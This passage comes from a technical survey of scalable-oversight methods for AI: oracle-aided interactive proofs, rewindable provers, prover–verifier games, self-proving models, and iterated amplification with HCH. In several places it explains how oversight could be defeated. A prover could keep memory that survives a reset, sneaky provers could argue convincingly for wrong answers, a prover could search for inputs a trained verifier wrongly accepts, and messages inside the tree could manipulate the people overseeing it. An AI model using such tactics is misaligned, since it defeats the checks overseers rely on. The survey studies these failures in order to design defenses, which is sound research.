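The one-question version doesn't require robustness, but it requires an oracle that can give values at points like x = 5. The prover commits to one polynomial G that encodes all its questions and another polynomial F that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point u and checks whether F(u) equals the oracle's value at G(u). If even one answer is false, the two sides are different polynomials and agree at very few points. For a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 2¹²⁸ possible points, a false answer passes this check with probability about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

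This doesn't contradict the impossibility result. As Barbara and colleagues explain, their proof needs two oracles that differ in only a few places, but two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere.

Any database has an extension of this kind, so the protocol could check a model's claims about a large public dataset. But somebody would first have to compute the extension, because its value at a random point can depend on every entry. Chen and colleagues hope that similar protocols will work for oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, but nobody has shown that a lawyer's judgment is such an oracle.

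### Questioning a prover that forgets

Guan and colleagues replace the cryptography with something developers can already do with their own models. A developer can save a model's state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask another question, which the model answers with no memory of the first. Guan and colleagues call a protocol that uses this ability a rewindable interactive proof.

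Suppose a prover has finished its list of two million answers and holds it in memory. The judge saves the prover's state, asks for entry 17, then restores the state and asks for entry 1,204. A prover that remembered the first question could adjust its second answer to fit. After a reset, its reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question. The saved state therefore fixes its reply to every possible question, as if the prover had written the whole list down in advance. This is the main step of the proof, and it holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Cross-examination in debate also relies on being able to restore a language model to an earlier state.

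The judge still has to know that the computation follows from the listed answers. The prover encodes its full record with an error-correcting code, which spreads each entry over many positions. The verifier's computer tests a small number of positions in the encoded record, and then the judge samples about 1.8/ε of the oracle's answers, or 18 for ε = 0.1. A false claim passes one run with probability at most 1/3, and further runs, each starting from the same saved state, make this probability as small as the judge likes. The prover's work is proportional to the length of the original computation. The verifier's computer reads the description of the computation once and then takes time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε.

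Guan and colleagues emphasize that all of this fails if the prover has any memory that survives the reset. A model that can write a file or send a message to another process could record which entries the judge has asked about. The saved state must also include the source of the model's random choices. A firm that runs the model in a sealed virtual machine could meet these conditions. But a firm that rents a model over the internet would have to trust the provider to meet them, and an agent with web access could store information in many places that the reset doesn't affect.

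### The digit experiment

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a task adapted from the first debate paper. The oracle is a small classifier that guesses the digit from six bright pixels of an image and is right 59.4 percent of the time. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checks whether most of its guesses agree with a proposed digit.

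The experiments used between 256 and 2²⁶ (about 67 million) sets. The verifier's median number of oracle queries was about 76 and stayed between 74 and 80 at every size, with an error probability below one in a trillion. At the largest size, running the computation directly took 840,000 times as many queries. The verifier was also faster than direct evaluation above about seven million sets, and took 12 percent as long at the largest size. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

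The theorem predicts the flat query count because the median robustness of these computations was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size. At a robustness of 0.31, the required sample is 77. Guan and colleagues selected the first 50 images for which the smallest computation gave the right digit and had a robustness of at least 1/8. The experiment therefore measures how many queries the protocol needs on robust tasks and provides no evidence about how common such tasks are.

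They also point out that the verifier didn't need a prover here. Anyone can estimate a majority by sampling about 76 guesses. A prover becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers, or when each answer determines the next question. For example, in a legal investigation where each document shows which one to read next, a judge can't jump to the 5,000th question without the earlier answers.

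A second experiment compared rewinding with Flock, a fast cryptographic proof system, on a computation with no oracle. The prover ran about twice as fast without the cryptography. Both experiments exclude the overhead of saving and restoring the prover's state, which may not be negligible for a large model that has to be reset before every question.

### Proofs that a judge can check later

The protocols above require a conversation, but *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) removes this requirement for robust computations that use limited memory. The prover keeps a short proof of its work so far and updates it after each step, which would suit an AI system that works with a user over a long period. The judge holds a secret key that hides which answers it will check.

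The secrecy is necessary. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that if anyone can check the proof by a fixed public procedure, and the public setup data are much shorter than the input, robustness is not enough to keep the number of questions small, even for a simple majority vote. If the prover can work out which answers the procedure will check, it can lie about the others.

Their alternative is for the oracle to sign its answers digitally. The prover then can't invent an answer, so the computation needn't be robust and the verifier doesn't need to ask any questions. This works well for a database whose owner signs each reply. It helps much less with human judgment, because a person would first have to give and sign every answer the computation uses. For the contract, the lawyer would have to give and sign all 2,001,000 answers, whereas in the other protocols the prover predicts them.

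### Whether human judgment is robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that changes with one human answer is unreliable. They suggest making a computation robust through redundancy, by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy protects against scattered mistakes much better than against deliberate lies. If the contract procedure takes the majority of 101 lawyers on each question, a prover can hide the one real conflict by falsifying only 51 of the 202 million answers. That makes ε about one in four million, so checking 2/ε answers would take about eight million judgments, four times as many as asking each question once.

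Broader questions don't solve this either. If each question covered a random group of 200 passages, any conflict would show up in about 1 percent of the groups, so the judge would need to check only about 200 groups. But each group contains 19,900 pairs of passages. Comparing every pair in 200 groups would take a lawyer about four million comparisons, twice as many as in the whole contract. The firm would save work only if lawyers could reliably notice a conflict while reading 200 passages at normal speed, which the contract example assumes they can't do.

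Guan and colleagues' example of a task that needs oversight may have the same problem. A model reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. A single email can establish a violation, and in that case one false answer about it reverses the result. Robustness is more plausible when a conclusion rests on many independent pieces of evidence, as in the drug review, or when it concerns average quality rather than the absence of any serious flaw.

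The theorems also treat the oracle as a fixed function, so if human answers are inconsistent, an honest prover will fail some checks, as in debates. A judge could allow a few mismatches when ε is as large as 0.31, since a false claim would produce about 24 of them in 76 checks. But if lawyers give an unexpected answer to 1 percent of questions and ε is also near 0.01, honest and dishonest provers would be hard to tell apart. Neither rephrasing nor a majority vote removes a misunderstanding that most lawyers share.

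Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

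## Models trained to convince a verifier

In the protocols described so far, theorists wrote the rules for both the prover and the verifier, and assumed the prover could follow them. In practice, a prover has to learn to do so. Developers can write the verifier by hand and train a model to satisfy it, or they can train both together and hope that a reliable way of checking emerges. The two approaches lead to different guarantees.

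### The prover–verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains two neural networks, a prover and a verifier. The verifier must answer a yes-or-no question that it can't settle alone, such as whether a long contract contains two conflicting clauses. The prover reads the whole contract and sends the verifier one message, such as the numbers of two clauses to check. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers, but it rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that is wrong. The networks therefore cooperate when the contract contains a conflict and compete otherwise.

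If p is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes", the prover's loss is −log p. The verifier's loss is −log p when the right answer is "yes" and −log(1 − p) when it is "no". Each network is trained to minimize its average loss. Ideally, they converge to a proof system that is both complete and sound.

Whether they do depends on the order of moves. A move here is the choice of a strategy, which in practice means a setting of the network's weights. Anil and colleagues consider eight orders, depending on who moves first and when the players learn which case they face:

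| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier sees the case before it chooses a strategy (four orders) | The verifier can always give the right answer for that one case, without checking anything |
| Prover, then verifier, then case | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
| Both at once, then case | Every sound and complete pair is an equilibrium, but so is a pair in which the verifier ignores the prover |
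| Verifier first, case later (two orders) | A pair is an equilibrium exactly when it is sound and complete |

The prover-first failure comes from the shape of the loss. Suppose half of all contracts contain a conflict. If the prover's messages carry no information, the verifier's best response is to assign "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier assign 0.9 for half the contracts and 0.1 for the other half, the prover's average loss rises to 1.20. A prover that must commit first therefore does best by sending messages that carry no information.

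When the verifier commits first, it can choose a check that only real proofs pass. The prover's best response is then to send a real proof whenever one exists. The theorem assumes that the verifier has access to such a check and that the check never makes mistakes.

Calculating how the prover would respond to every change in the verifier takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn and tested the trained verifier afterwards. In one task, the verifier had to detect whether a small image contained a plus sign of a certain color. It could process only part of the image, and the prover's message specified which part. To test the verifier, they froze it and attacked it, either by training the prover further or by optimizing the messages directly. The verifier still detected every real case, and its precision, the share of its positive answers that were correct,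 was at least 99 percent. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover had a precision of zero under the same attacks.

### Longer conversations and worst cases

A verifier that receives only one message and is allowed no errors can settle a limited set of questions. For example, a message identifying two conflicting clauses can prove that a contract has a conflict, but no similarly short message can prove that it has none. In complexity terms, the game can settle only questions in NP, the same class as a one-move debate.

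*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) allows several rounds of questions and a small chance of error, which extends the game to problems in PSPACE. This extension relies on the algebraic theorem IP = PSPACE, so it doesn't carry over to a human judge. The paper also shows that equilibria and proof systems no longer match in the 2021 game once errors are allowed. In its counterexample, a valid proof system is not an equilibrium because the prover can gain by switching to messages that make the verifier accept more false claims.

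A verifier that minimizes its average loss can also accept most flawed drafts. Suppose 99 percent of a firm's drafts are good, and the only available check passes 90 percent of good drafts and 50 percent of flawed ones. A verifier that minimizes its average log loss would run the check on only a tenth of drafts and accept the rest unread, so it would accept 95 percent of flawed drafts.

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore define the losses by worst-case error rates. The verifier's loss is its highest error rate on any true claim plus its highest error rate on any false claim. The prover's loss is the first rate minus the second. In the example, the verifier now does best by checking every draft, because the two rates then add up to 0.6 instead of 1. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, when a valid proof system exists, the valid systems are exactly the approximate equilibria of this game with the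 verifier moving first.

Finding such an equilibrium is much harder than defining it, because nobody can use a finite dataset to measure the worst case over all inputs. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which training on average error is enough. Roughly, the worst case in the data must resemble the worst case overall, and a strategy with a low average error must also do nearly as well as possible on the hardest examples. They note that these conditions don't always hold. A third network could search for hard inputs, but somebody would have to know the right answers for the inputs it found.

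In the main experiment, GPT-4o argued about whether Python programs, some with a planted bug, met their specifications, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged. The multi-round protocol raised accuracy by about 11 percent over a verifier trained alone. Part of that gain may come from a weak baseline, because a change to the training procedure also made the verifier trained alone much more accurate.

### A fixed verifier and a trained prover

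Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, write the verifier by hand and train only the prover. Their definition of a self-proving model combines two guarantees of different kinds:

- Soundness belongs to the verifier V. For every input, every wrong answer and every prover, V accepts with probability at most s.
- Verifiability belongs to the model. It is the probability that the model gives an answer and convinces V of it, when inputs come from a distribution μ. A model is β-self-proving if this probability is at least β.

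The first guarantee is worst-case and doesn't depend on training data. The second is an average over μ, because training can't make a model succeed on every input. Together they imply that the model is correct on at least a β − s fraction of inputs drawn from μ.

The paper's example is computing the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers. To prove that the GCD of 212 and 159 is 53, the model supplies two more integers, 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The first check shows that 53 is a common divisor, so it can't be larger than the GCD. The second shows that 53 is a sum of multiples of 212 and 159, so the GCD divides it and can't be larger than 53. If the model outputs 51, the verifier rejects it whatever integers come with it, because 51 doesn't divide 212.

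### An unfamiliar input

Amit and colleagues trained their model on numbers up to 10,000. Suppose a user asks about 30,030 and 39,039, whose GCD is 3,003. The model might go wrong in two ways:

1. It answers 3,003 but supplies the integers 3 and −2. The verifier computes 3 × 30,030 − 2 × 39,039 = 12,012 and rejects a correct answer.
2. It answers 1,001, which does divide both numbers. Every sum of multiples of the two numbers is a multiple of 3,003, so no integers can give 1,001, and the verifier rejects a wrong answer.

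The correct proof uses 4 and −3, and the verifier would accept it from anyone. The model is therefore less useful outside its training distribution, but its wrong answers are no more likely to pass. The user can't tell the two rejections apart and learns only that the model failed to prove its answer.

This protection is complete for the GCD because s is zero. When s is positive, many accepted answers can still be wrong on an unfamiliar distribution. Suppose the model proves a right answer on 1 percent of new inputs and gives a wrong answer on the other 99 percent, and the verifier accepts wrong answers 1 percent of the time. About half of all accepted answers would be wrong. Repeating the check ten times independently, with fresh random questions each time, fixes this by reducing s from 10⁻² to 10⁻²⁰.

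### How a model learns to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues describe two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates exchanges that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model attempts its own proofs and learns from the ones the verifier accepts.

The first method has a convergence theorem. The number of examples needed to reach verifiability 1 − ε grows with the square of the proof's length and with 1/ε², so a proof twice as long may need four times as many examples. The theorem assumes that the training objective has a single peak, which is generally not true for neural networks.

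A small transformer trained only to compute GCDs was right 99.8 percent of the time but proved none of its answers. A model trained with transcript learning was right 98.8 percent of the time and proved its answer 60.3 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the proof rate to 78.3 percent after more than a month of training on one GPU. The best method, which added intermediate calculation steps to the training examples, reached a proof rate of 96.0 percent.

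Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback has its own coverage requirement, called base-model coverage. The base model must already produce acceptable proofs fairly often, because it learns nothing from rejected attempts. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, a batch of 2,048 has about a 0.2 percent chance of containing a success. Base-model coverage affects whether training works, but not whether V is sound.

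Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models on mathematics, as an implementation of their idea. But many such systems compare the model's final answer with an answer key, which a user with a new question doesn't have. Models that write proofs for checkers such as Lean come closer to the definition, because the same checker works on new questions.

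All of this requires a task with a mathematical definition of correctness and a verifier proven sound. The contract has neither, and the protocols that Chen and colleagues designed for human judgment need assumptions such as robustness.

### Solutions that people can follow

Researchers have gone back to trained verifiers for reasoning in ordinary language. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied the prover–verifier game to grade-school mathematics. A helpful prover wrote correct solutions, a sneaky prover wrote incorrect ones, and both learned to convince a weaker verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the helpful prover became more accurate over training and the verifier became harder to fool. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that such training also makes solutions easier for human raters to check in limited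 time.

The improvement came with lower accuracy. A model trained only for correctness solved about 80 percent of the problems, while the model trained in the game solved about 60 percent. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, suggest that the legibility tax arises because one model has to find the answer and explain it at the same time. They separate these tasks by training a solver only for correctness, so it can write its solution in any form, and then having a translator rewrite the solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. In its sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

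In their theorem, the verifier again moves first, and the players are at an equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts the faithful translator's correct solutions and rejects every solution with a wrong answer. The proof considers what each player could gain by changing strategy. If the verifier would accept some wrong solution, the sneaky translator could earn more by switching to it. If the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it would earn more by restoring it.

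The proof assumes that there is a verifier that classifies every solution correctly. A verifier that accurate might not need an explanation at all, and a small trained model won't be that accurate. The rewards are also averages over a distribution of problems, so the equilibrium doesn't constrain how the verifier behaves on problems that never come up in training.

Kim and Lee tested the method with Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier, both old models by now. On 1,024 test problems, they found:

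| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so it lost almost none of the solver's accuracy. But the gap between this method and the ordinary game may exaggerate the benefit of dividing the work between solver and translator. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could also explain its low score. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, although the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

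The solver was wrong on 43 percent of the test problems. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator generates the most convincing argument it can for the wrong answer, and the user depends entirely on the verifier to catch the error.

### What a trained verifier has seen

A prover can over-optimize against a trained verifier, just as a policy can against a reward model. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts one in a thousand flawed arguments like those in its training data. A prover that can test 5,000 independent variations then has about a 99 percent chance of finding one that passes. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that good average performance in model-based checkers can hide systematic failures that a prover could exploit. Calibrating a checker's scores on labelled data doesn't remove the problem, because the guarantee then depends on how well those data represent the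 cases the checker is used on.

Training against a sneaky prover helps by collecting data where the verifier is weak. Kim and Lee train a new verifier in each round on arguments from all rounds so far, giving each round twice the weight of the one before. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing false arguments, which suggests the verifier had become more robust. But the verifier has still been trained only on the tricks that this translator found. Anil and colleagues concede that their own attacks have a similar gap, since a frozen verifier might accept false proofs that are hard to find. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods, in their current form, should not be taken as guaranteeing safety.

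*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes an algorithm that, under strong assumptions, learns a verifier that never accepts a faulty argument. The algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate verifiers, one of which is correct. It discards every candidate that disagrees with the training examples, then accepts a new argument only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The correct verifier is always among them, so the algorithm rejects every faulty argument, even on inputs unlike the training data. This is the same idea as pessimism in preference learning, and it fails in the same way if the correct verifier isn't on the list.

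The data then determine only what share of correct arguments the algorithm rejects. With m examples and H candidates, that share is at most roughly H/m. For a million candidates, 100 million examples would reduce it to about 1 percent, ignoring constants. Because this bound grows with H itself, it guarantees nothing for a neural network of realistic size. The pessimistic bound for policies depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

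Training also requires correctly labelled examples. Grade-school problems come with answers, and programs come with tests. A firm training a model to write better contracts than any lawyer has written could plant conflicts in good drafts, much as Hammond and Adam-Day planted bugs in programs. The firm would know where those conflicts were, but drafts it labelled as good might contain others that no lawyer had noticed, and the verifier would learn to accept them.

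## Iterated amplification and the tree of consulted humans

Iterated amplification produces labels for work that nobody can judge directly. Copies of the model answer easier questions, and a person combines their answers into a label.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues write H for the person, X for the model, and Amplify(H, X) for the person working with several copies of the model. For a firm that wants a model to judge long contracts, the loop would go as follows:

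1. A lawyer receives a question, such as whether a contract protects the client. The lawyer asks a subquestion, perhaps what the client owes if a delivery is late, and a copy of X answers it. After a fixed number of subquestions, the lawyer answers the original question.
2. A second model, H′, learns from records of these sessions to predict the lawyer's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes the lawyer's place and, with copies of X, answers far more questions than the lawyer has time for.
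4. X learns to give those answers directly, without asking subquestions.

All four steps run in parallel and keep repeating. X starts out answering at random, so at first it can learn only what the lawyer can answer alone. Once X can answer those questions, the lawyer can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer too. The lawyer never has to read the whole contract, because each subquestion can be about a smaller part of it.

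If the person consults two copies of the model in each round, the model imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people after n rounds. After 20 rounds, the group has about a million people.

Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. It used a neural network to guide a slow search through possible moves, then trained the network to predict what the search would choose. The rules of Go determine who won, but amplification has no such outside check. How the person splits questions and combines the replies entirely determines what counts as a good answer.

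### A person who can consult copies of themselves

If training worked perfectly and went on forever, the model would approach a limit called HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano (2018) defines it in *Humans Consulting HCH* by imagining a man named Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano proposed HCH as the best precise definition he knew of a person's enlightened judgment, but admitted that it had plenty of problems.

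In weak HCH, each copy receives a question, returns an answer of limited length and disappears. In strong HCH, Hugh can consult the same copy more than once, and messages can contain pointers, which are references to other copies or to texts too long for anyone to read in full.

The definition doesn't always determine an answer. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, nobody in the tree works on it, and any answer is consistent with the definition. One commenter imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Each copy would then correctly predict that Hugh repeats the answer, so the answer would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that such solutions can exist when questions can lead back to themselves, and that designers would have to work to rule them out. The simplest remedy is for Hugh to ask only questions smaller than the one he received, so that every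 branch ends with a question he can answer alone.

No one can build an infinite tree of people, so Christiano also defines a version for a real prediction algorithm P. This version outputs P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting the same system. It can't be more capable than P, and Christiano suspected it would be less capable.

### The inductive argument

The case for trusting the final model is an induction. Suppose the first model imitates a trustworthy person. If the model in one round is trustworthy, then a trustworthy person working with copies of it should be too, and so should the next model, which imitates them. Repeating this step covers every later round. The argument needs four premises:

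- Questions decompose. Cotra's version is that some people, given enough time, memory and assistants as able as themselves, could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could.
- The start is trustworthy. The person has good judgment and good intentions, and the first model copies both.
- Imitation is close enough. Training must not drop something the person values or add a goal the person lacks.
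- Errors do not compound. A small loss in each round must remain small after many rounds.

The induction also assumes that trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole, which is the main point that critics dispute.

### How errors compound

Suppose a lawyer splits a question into ten subquestions, copies of the lawyer split each of those into ten, and more copies split each of the results into ten again. The tree then has 1,000 leaf answers. If each answer has a 99.9 percent chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37 percent, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

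Training adds errors at every level as well. Let e be the model's error rate on questions of one depth, b the number of subquestions, and δ the error that the person and the imitation step add. If one wrong subanswer is enough to spoil the result, the error rate one level up is at most

b·e + δ.

With b = 10 and e and δ both starting at 0.1 percent, the bound rises to 1.1 percent, then 11.1 percent, then 111 percent, which is vacuous.

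The error rate stays low, however, if the person can tolerate a wrong subanswer. Suppose the lawyer pursues three separate lines of reasoning and takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two lines fail, so the error rate one level up is about 3e² + δ, which stays near 0.1 percent at any depth. Amplification therefore benefits from the same kind of stability that debate needs.

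Voting on each step can also reduce errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs one disk at a time. With 20 disks it takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. They gave each move to a fresh call of a language model and sampled answers until one led the others by k votes. The system made every move correctly, using relatively small models. For a question with two candidate answers, where each sample is right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

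1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

In the contract example, a lead of two votes reduces the error on each leaf from one in a thousand to about one in a million. The chance that all 1,000 leaves are right is then 99.9 percent.

This requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one. If the model misreads a type of clause 60 percent of the time, the same vote picks the right reading only 31 percent of the time, which is worse than asking once. Meyerson and colleagues also specified the steps in advance, whereas in amplification someone has to work them out.

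### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, the model was given a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and had to compute where an item would be after k shuffles. For k = 20, the program asked where the item would be after ten shuffles, then where an item starting there would be after ten more. It split each of those questions the same way until it reached single shuffles, which it could look up. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a chain of 64 variable assignments.

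The model learned all five tasks without access to true answers to the full questions. Training took at most modestly more steps than supervised learning from correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. To learn how to split questions, the loop called the hand-written program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples to learn how to answer them.

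Errors passed between levels. The model was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, and at each depth that system was slightly less accurate than the model was one level below. The program also included some checks. In the shortest-path task, for example, it returned a question mark if a proposed first step wasn't connected to the starting point.

Christiano and colleagues stress that the experiments did not test whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, because every task came with a known decomposition.

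### Recursive models in 2025 and 2026

More recent systems use the tree directly, instead of training a model to replace it. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a model that handles very long inputs by calling itself on parts of them. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to do this, with only 1,000 examples from unrelated domains, improved its results by a median of 28.3 percent across four tasks.

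Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, trained a small model to solve logic puzzles by trying one value at a time and calling itself on what remained. It got 64 percent of the hard puzzles right after training only on easier ones. Guessing would score 50 percent, and older general models scored about the same. They also trained models to reproduce an exact solver's search on a 4-by-4 Go board. The recursive model reproduced 38.5 percent of searches longer than any in training, while a model that wrote all its reasoning in a single sequence reproduced 1.0 percent.

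Deeper trees have been harder to use with models that lack such training. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports that one level of recursion raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on a long-text test from 0 to 42.1 percent. With two levels, models called themselves endlessly and their answers broke down. These were single runs of 20 samples, so the figures are rough.

In all of this work, the designers could score results against a correct answer. Amplification is closer to the opposite case, in which people handle the parts a model is unsure of. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had a model divide oversight tasks into subtasks, fill in the ones it was confident about and leave the rest to human raters. With this help, committees of three raters were right 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent without it. But on questions that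 the model alone got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison is observational. On one dataset, the model filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers, and a lawyer coordinating a tree could easily end up doing the same.

*Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks* proposes also training the splitting, by rewarding a model for dividing a hard task into pieces that a weaker model can handle. It leaves open whether alignment on the pieces implies alignment of the whole.

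### What the tree could compute

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, applied the complexity analysis from the first debate paper to amplification in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020). He treated the person as any polynomial-time algorithm that can consult the model, and assumed that training always finds the optimal model. A scheme reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a strategy that makes the optimal model's answers correct.

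Hubinger first proved that weak HCH reaches PSPACE, the same class as debate. In the proof, each copy of the person carries out one step of a computation and passes the entire memory to the next copy. The messages must have polynomial length, so the memory must too.

Later that month, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), Hubinger corrected the result upward to EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. In the new strategy, copies ask each other for a few facts at a time instead of passing along the whole memory. To find what memory cell j contains after step i, a copy asks about step i − 1, such as what the cell contained and where the machine was working, and then applies the machine's rule. The copies it asks do the same for step i − 2, and so on back to the start. Even for a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, i has at most 31 digits, so every question is short.

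Strong HCH reaches further, because a pointer can refer to a memory of any size. The corrected list includes:

| Scheme | Class it reaches |
|---|---|
| Imitating a person alone | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Weak HCH | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP (solutions that take exponential time to check) |
| Strong HCH | R (everything a program can decide in finite time) |

Hubinger proved only that each scheme reaches at least its class. Yang and colleagues prove a matching upper limit for a language model that calls itself, which has much the same structure as weak HCH. If each call can hold only a polynomial amount of text, no such system can solve problems outside EXP, however it organizes the calls. They also show that a fixed number of levels gives only PSPACE. Solving every problem in EXP may require exponentially many levels.

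That requirement is one reason the list doesn't predict what a trained model could do. The strategy for 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs a tree with that many levels, and training would have to find a model that gives the tree's answer in one step. One commenter under Hubinger's first post objected that no real computer could reach the optimum the proofs assume, and Lechner and colleagues later made much the same objection to debate. Another commenter objected to treating people as polynomial-time algorithms. A person can solve a tiny instance of a very hard logic problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P.

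The correspondence also provides little evidence about trust, because the person in these proofs follows a machine's rule one step at a time and exercises no judgment. If the machine were running a harmful program, the copies would run it without anyone noticing.

### Whether the tree deserves trust

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime researcher on AI risk, made this worry his main objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky compares the tree to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce fluent Chinese replies. Those replies could order a meal, but the man's taste in food would have no influence on the order. Similarly, if the tree as a whole understands something that no person in it understands, the people's good intentions can't guide how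 the tree uses that understanding.

Christiano agrees that combining aligned agents doesn't automatically produce an aligned system. He argues that misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, so the aim is to start with agents that lack harmful pressures and combine them without adding any.

As a test case about insight, Yudkowsky imagines workers who each live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that depends on calculus and has no simple everyday metaphor. Unless somebody understands the whole idea, he expects the workers to be operating a machine they don't understand.

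Christiano is more optimistic about short-lived workers. In the discussion of *Humans Consulting HCH*, he guessed that ten levels of people, each with one day and ten questions, might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages can contain pointers. That is about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. The person who had asked doubted this because one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Christiano concedes that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but believes this would eventually produce good enough answers to the questions we face.

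Tacit knowledge is as much a problem here as in debate. An experienced lawyer may sense that a clause is dangerous without being able to say why. The 2018 paper offers two partial answers. A decomposition needn't be efficient, because the combined answer only has to be slightly better than the model's own to provide a training signal. The trained model also needn't reason as the tree does, so it can learn its own holistic shortcuts. But those shortcuts can only reproduce the tree's answers. If no arrangement of short written messages reveals that the clause is dangerous, the clause will be labelled safe in the training data.

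Messages passed within the tree might also manipulate the people in it. Yudkowsky expects that if a large tree ends up searching for answers its members approve of, the search will find messages that exploit their weaknesses. Christiano agrees that this would defeat the scheme. He thinks they disagree about whether people can divide up difficult thinking without such a search, and suggests settling the question with experiments on simple tasks. The risk is greater when developers use the amplified system to give rewards, as Christiano and colleagues expected for many important applications, because training then pushes the new model toward whatever wins approval.

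Pure imitation avoids that incentive, but only if the copy is very close. Yudkowsky notes that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is harder to build a Go program that plays exactly like a historical master than one that beats him. A copy that only passes for human could still hide anything a human observer would miss. Christiano doesn't expect perfect imitation. He hopes that the amplified overseer, being smarter than the model it trains, can inspect the model's reasoning, and that other methods can find inputs on which the model would behave badly. These are separate research problems, and he says that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

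### Which questions the model practises on

Imitation has become easier, and the theory behind it has improved. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* notes that developers can now cheaply reproduce most or all of a model's performance by training a weaker model on its outputs. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) proves that a learner can imitate T-step reasoning from a number of examples that doesn't grow with T. The method takes a vote among about log T models (28 for a million steps at 99 percent confidence), then trains a single model to copy the vote. But the guarantee holds only for prompts from the training distribution.

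Amplification has the same restriction at every round. Christiano and colleagues note that the training questions must cover all the subquestions that come up, as well as the questions people care about. In the shuffling task, a model that practised only on 32 to 63 shuffles would never learn the shorter sequences that those answers depend on. If the researchers had drawn the number of shuffles evenly from 2 to 63, only 3 percent of the questions would have involved two or three shuffles. They instead divided the questions equally among five levels of difficulty.

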